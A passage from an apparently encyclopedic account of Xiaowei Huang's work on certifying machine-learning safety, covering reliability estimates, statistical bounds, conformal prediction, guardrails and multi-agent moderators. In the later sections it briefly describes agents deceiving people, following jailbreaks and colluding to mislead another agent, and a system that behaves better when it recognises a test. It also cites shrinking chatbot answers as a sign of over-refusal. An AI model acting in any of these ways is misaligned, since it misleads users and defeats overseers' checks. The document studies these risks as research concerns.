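Dong and colleagues could not assign a number to the top of the tree. They proposed comparing the vehicle with human divers and operators of remote-controlled robots, but noted that data on how often those people fail may be lacking. The safety case therefore shows how such an argument would work but does not establish that this vehicle is safe.

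### Measuring how often the network is wrong

Most of the new technical work went into the last step. The quantity to estimate is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input it meets in use. The method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct class.
2. Estimate from data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
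3. Estimate what fraction of each cell the network misclassifies, by trying random inputs from it.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results.

Step 2 gives more weight to failures in the conditions where the system will operate. Step 3 accounts for robustness, because its random inputs can include adversarial examples.

Dong and colleagues illustrated this with a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square of 62,500 cells into two classes. They also tried two similar datasets, one sparse and one dense. An earlier version of the method had won Wei Huang the challenge's award for the most original approach among 32 teams.

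| Dataset | Error on ordinary test points | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The gap is more likely to come from an assumption that Dong and colleagues themselves call strong than from the networks' robustness, which was their explanation. Many cells contain no data, so nobody knows their correct class, and the method takes a majority vote of the network's own answers. Wherever the network is consistently wrong, the method counts it as right. This would also explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data. Robustness is hard to accept as the full explanation because, if the test points come from the same distribution as future inputs, the test error already estimates the failure rate in use, and the two columns should roughly agree.

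The confidence bounds may also contain an error. For the Siemens example, the published 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That matches the stated formula only if the figures labelled as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Images have too many cells to list, so for the underwater vehicle Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers and estimated in that smaller space how likely different images are. They then tested a random sample of cells. They plot the vehicle's failure rate as curves that stabilize as the sample grows, and give no single reliability figure in the text. Training the network on adversarial examples lowered the failure rate.

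The same training may have done more harm than good on a small wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. It cut the network's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warned that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

On his home page, Huang says the lab's safety cases have been validated on real systems, including an underwater vehicle. In this study the wheeled robot was real, but the underwater vehicle was a simulation modelled on one in the researchers' laboratory, and tests in a physical wave tank were still planned. The argument also covers only how the vehicle classifies objects. Dong and colleagues left locating and tracking them, and detecting them in time, for later work.

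### A textbook, two workshops and a prize

Huang wrote the textbook *Machine Learning Safety* (2023) with Jin, then his PhD student, and Ruan. Its 17 chapters are in four parts, which go from the properties that a safe model should have, through the threats to them, to solutions. The methods it teaches include formal verification. Huang's home page reported more than 61,000 accesses of the book by April 2026, which is a better measure of its reach than of how many people read it.

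According to the same page, he has co-chaired the SafeAI workshop at AAAI and the AISafety workshop at IJCAI every year since 2019. Both are large general AI conferences, so the workshops bring safety research to people who don't specialise in it. dblp lists him as an editor of the workshops' proceedings in 2023 and 2024, alongside researchers such as John McDermid and José Hernández-Orallo.

He also led a team in a British and American government competition on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations learn from data without revealing it. The team won a prize at the first stage and special recognition for novel modelling and design at the second. Its entry was probably SPACE, a project on decentralised learning that he, Zhao and Dong began in November 2022, shortly after Huang announced funding from the competition.

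### Present roles and grants

As of 2026, Huang is Head of Artificial Intelligence for Liverpool's School of Computer Science and Informatics. He was previously research lead of a larger school that included electrical engineering. He belongs to the College of Experts of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and contributes to a joint American and European group that is writing standards for AI in aviation.

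His largest current project is RobustifAI, which aims to make generative AI more reliable by combining neural networks with logic and formal verification. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists Liverpool as its coordinator, with 18 partners. TU Wien Informatics' *RobustifAI Launch!* (2025) gives a budget of €9.3 million, a start date of 1 June 2025 and a duration of 36 months. Another partner, Masaryk University, names Huang as the person responsible at Liverpool.

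The partners include Siemens, Thales, Collins Aerospace and the Hebrew University group led by Guy Katz, whose Reluplex was the main rival to DLV in 2017. They plan to try their methods on self-driving cars, robots that help care for patients, and centres that monitor computer networks for attacks.

RobustifAI also accounts for most of the difference between two totals for Huang's project funding. His university profile, in text written before the lab moved in 2022, says he had led, or led Liverpool's part in, projects worth more than £1.86 million. His home page in 2026 says more than £10 million. Both totals seem to count the full value of each project, including partners' shares.

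The other new grant comes from the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. AISI's funding announcement describes only three of the winning projects, and Huang's is not among them, so the evidence for his award is his own home page, which doesn't give the amount. He says there that the grant is for estimating how often AI agents fail in very rare ways, such as deceiving people or following a jailbreak prompt, which is designed to get around a model's safeguards.

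## What does he think can be guaranteed about an AI system?

Huang wants every AI system in a safety-critical setting to come with a certification guarantee, but the kind of guarantee he expects has changed. With DLV, his Oxford verifier, he tried to prove that a network makes no mistakes in a region around an image. By 2023 he and his co-authors were arguing for a statistical guarantee, which is a bound on a system's error rate that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions.

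Such a bound is also meant for people outside engineering. EnnCore (2025), a publicly funded British project on verifying neural networks, held a workshop in Liverpool that Huang co-organised. The organisers wrote that a mathematically proved figure for a model's risks would give users a reason to trust the model and give regulators evidence. In his slides *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, Huang also translates the EU AI Act's demands on high-risk systems into technical properties such as robustness, privacy and fairness.

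### Four stages

On his University of Liverpool home page, Huang divides his work on AI safety into four stages.

| Stage | Main methods | Huang's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | DLV | "The gold standard", but "NP-hard and doesn't scale to production networks" |
| Tighter theoretical bounds | PAC-Bayesian bounds | Tighter than before, "but still loose for large models" |
| Statistical guarantees | Conformal prediction, randomised smoothing | "The practical sweet spot" |
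| Language models and agents | Rare-event estimation, guardrails | Current work |

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, and no known algorithm solves all cases of any of them quickly. For neural networks, the difficulty comes from the number of possible ReLU on-off patterns.

The second stage moved from individual images to how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Under a common form of the PAC-Bayesian bound, this gap is at most √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of training examples, and KL measures how far training has moved the network's parameters (strictly, a probability distribution over them) from a starting point chosen without looking at the data. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 5,000, the error rate on new data is at most 22 percentage points above the training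 error. With a KL of 100,000, the limit exceeds 100 points and is useless. Huang and his students looked for training methods that keep KL small, for example by discouraging neurons in the same layer from having similar weights, but large networks have so many parameters that the bound stays loose.

The stages overlap more than the table suggests. *Verification and Validation of Deep Learning* (Huang, 2021), a talk, already put statistical evaluation next to formal verification. A year later, *Towards Certification of Deep Learning* (Huang, 2022) presented verification as one of five activities, along with falsification, explanation, enhancement and reliability assessment. In later slides, Huang concludes that no single method can certify deep learning. He still uses formal verification, and his home page lists new papers on it as late as 2025, but he no longer expects it to be enough.

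### The argument for a statistical guarantee

Huang's fullest statement on the subject is *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), written with five co-authors, including Bensalem and Cheng.

Bensalem and colleagues start with the probability that the network gets its next input wrong, which the SOLITUDE team had estimated. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, already uses the same measure under the name "probability of failure on demand". They split this error into three parts. The first arises because training may not have found the best parameters for the network's design, and the second because the design itself may be unable to represent the best possible classifier. The third remains however good the training and design are, for instance because people disagree about the correct label.

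They give several reasons why nobody can prove that the error is zero. Engineers can build extremely reliable conventional software because they have a specification, but people use machine learning for tasks they can't specify. Verifiers that compute approximate bounds can handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while real systems have millions. The environment also changes in ways that nobody can foresee in an offline check. Testing doesn't make up for these limits, because higher coverage, which Huang's own DeepConcolic is designed to achieve, correlates only weakly with finding more faults.

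For the most critical conventional software, an assessor can sometimes argue that the program may have no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think this is unrealistic for a neural network because its failures are so easy to find. They therefore propose certifying the network together with a runtime monitor, a second program that checks each input and warns when the network may be wrong. Rejecting every input would make the system safe but useless, so the monitor should accept as many inputs as possible while keeping a guarantee on those it accepts.

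The monitor could work like this:

1. Record the network's internal activations on many inputs for which the correct answer is known.
2. Group similar activations and draw a box around each group. A box is positive if the network's decisions there were good and negative if they were bad.
3. When a new input falls in a positive box, accept the network's decision. When it falls in a negative box, reject it.
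4. For each box, use the known points inside it to bound how often the monitor's verdict is wrong.
5. Bound how often future inputs will fall outside the boxes that the monitor can judge with confidence.

Combining the two bounds should give a statement of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε". Bensalem and colleagues left the derivation to future work.

A crude version is easy to derive if the boxes are fixed before the data are collected. With 100 positive boxes, about 760 error-free points in each would show, with 95% confidence overall, that the network is wrong on at most 1% of the inputs the monitor accepts. But that takes about 76,000 labelled points, none of which can have been used to draw the boxes, because a box tends to look better on the points it was drawn to fit.

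They also want to extend the component's guarantee to the whole vehicle or robot. Engineers would write the system's requirements in temporal logic, a tool from Huang's earlier field, but basic statements such as "there is a pedestrian" would have an error limit and a confidence level. If failures of the vision system may coincide with other failures, the limit has to apply to the particular input. Otherwise an average over all inputs is enough.

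Bensalem and colleagues accept that their guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures never happen. For complex AI systems, they support a "probabilistic" view of safety over a "binary" one, in which engineers find the exact boundary of safe operation and stay inside it. *What, Indeed* contains no experiments with the monitor, although Huang's home page lists a 2024 paper on building symbolic monitors from hidden layers. Other researchers have since called for a similar change of view for robots and vehicles, in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025).

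### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, one of the two methods in Huang's "sweet spot", is not used in the 2023 proposal. It works with any trained classifier and needs only some labelled examples that were not used in training. Suppose we have 99 of these calibration examples and can tolerate an error rate of 10%.

1. Score each example by how badly the network did on it, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
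2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new image, score every possible label in the same way and list those at or below the threshold.

The list contains the correct label with at least 90% probability if the new image comes from the same source as the rest. In that case, when the new image's score for its correct label is ranked with the 99 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

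The method scales because this argument doesn't depend on the network's size. But it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. If we calibrate a car's vision system in summer, the 90% may not hold in snow, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can break the assumption.

Huang describes these methods as giving "per-input certificates", which is only partly true of conformal prediction. Each input gets its own list, but the 90% is an average across inputs. If children make up a ninth of the cases, the method could average 90% while being right 95% of the time on adults and 50% on children.

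Randomised smoothing fits the description better. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and one answer wins at least 90% of the time, a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guarantees that no change to the input smaller than 0.64 can alter the answer. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and it is not completely certain because the 90% is estimated from a finite sample.

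### Failures too rare to see in testing

An error rate of 10% is far too high for many uses, but the same tools need a lot of data when the target is very low. For an error rate of one in a million, conformal prediction needs 999,999 calibration examples before it can rule out any label.

Ordinary testing has the same problem. A system that fails with probability p passes 1,000 independent tests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. So after 1,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A system at that limit would still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

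Huang is now working on this problem for language models. The University of Liverpool's *Professor Xiaowei Huang* page lists a grant for rare-event estimation by "subset simulation", running from March 2026 to February 2027, which is probably his Alignment Project award. Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event through a chain of more common ones. If one run in ten comes somewhat close to a failure, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on for six steps, the failure has a probability of one in a million. But 1,000 runs at each step, or 6,000 in total, may be enough to estimate that probability.

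This method needs a score for how close a run came to failing. It is much easier to score how close a car came to a wall than how close a chatbot came to deceiving someone. The result is also an estimate, which can be too low if some failures lie off the simulation's path. The talk *Low probability estimation* covers another approach, based on the model's internals.

### Language models, guardrails and groups of agents

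In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) concluded that verification methods that analyse a network's parameters would not work well on language models. They recommended black-box methods, which need only inputs and outputs. They also pointed out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. DLV's definition of safety does not fit such a system, because the answer can change even when the input stays the same.

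If a language model is too hard to verify, another option is to add a guardrail, a program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks or changes them when necessary. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reviews three open-source guardrails. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard, is itself a language model, so its reliability depends on how well it interprets the categories it has to detect. Dong and colleagues expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other unless guardrails came with provable guarantees.

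They found it harder to decide what to guarantee. Fairness and toxicity have no precise definition without a context. For example, a general chatbot might treat a word like "gun" as a warning sign, but the word is routine in crime prevention. Requirements also conflict. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023, and ask whether refusing is always the most intelligent response. They want a group of experts from several disciplines to set the requirements for each use. They also want designers to combine learned components for common cases with explicit rules for rare ones.

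They also rate methods from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. Common attacks are at level 1, some testing methods at 5 or 6, and sampling methods with statistical or optimisation guarantees between 7 and 9. This last group includes the reliability estimate for SOLITUDE's underwater vehicle. That rating seems generous, given how much the estimate relied on the network's own outputs.

Huang has also returned to groups of agents, the subject of his Sydney years. *Position* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is about systems in which several language models work together. If ten agents in a row each pass on a message correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final message is right only about 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues fear that accuracy could be even lower, because agents can accept and reinforce each other's false statements. Agents may also understand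 the same words differently. For example, when one car warns others to "slow down due to road conditions", each may slow down by a different amount.

They propose a moderator that combines explicit rules, formal verification and human oversight. It would track how uncertainty spreads and keep the probability of corrupted knowledge below a proven limit. This is a research agenda, and they do not build or test the moderator. Huang's home page describes a later finding that colluding agents can mislead another agent using only true evidence. A moderator that checked whether each message was true would miss this deception.

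### Objections

Some critics say that formal methods are too rigid or slow for the largest models. Huang and his co-authors respond in a second paper on groups of agents, *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). They accept that verifying the full system is impractical and suggest checking its arguments instead. In the debate protocol they cite, two models argue about an answer and a verifier checks only a few crucial steps. In theory, an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one whose computing power is unlimited. The protocol still needs a verifier who can judge those steps correctly.

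Gagandeep Singh, who develops verification methods at the University of Illinois, is more direct. In the announcement for *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (2026), he says new methods can already certify some properties of frontier systems, including whether they write secure code.

Martinez Sune, defending the "guaranteed safe AI" programme in an online forum, argues that a procedure for computing a probability bound can count as a guarantee if we know how fast its results converge. By that standard, much of Huang's recent work provides guarantees, even though a statistical bound may seem too weak for the term.

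A more serious objection is that robustness to small input changes is weak evidence about a system's aims. A language model could give the same answer to every rewording of a question and be lying each time. Huang acknowledges in his slides that verification has mostly dealt with robustness. His closest reply is the new work on rare events, which covers deceptive behaviour by agents but measures only how often a system deceives people in tests. If a system can recognise a test and behave better during it, the tests no longer resemble real use, and the statistical guarantee fails. Bensalem and colleagues do not discuss this case. In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Yoshua Bengio hopes to address alignment itself with quantitative guarantees, based on the probabilities of competing hypotheses given the evidence.

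A guarantee needs a specification, and for general-purpose AI there may not be one. Huang concedes this more openly than any other objection. In his slides, he says that it can be impossible for human experts to write a complete specification, and asks how to deal with this. His papers offer two partial answers. Experts can write requirements for one use at a time, as with guardrails, or a monitor can learn from labelled examples. The first means giving up on certifying a general-purpose model for every use. The second shifts the difficulty from writing a specification to labelling examples, and where people disagree about what is toxic or fair, part of the error can never be removed.

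Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic, arguing in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that research could plausibly give AI systems quantitative guarantees while keeping them competitive with systems that lack them. Max Tegmark, one of their co-authors, says in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without knowing how often it causes side effects. But a drug trial counts listed side effects in a defined group of patients, whereas for a general-purpose model someone must first decide which uses and harms to include.
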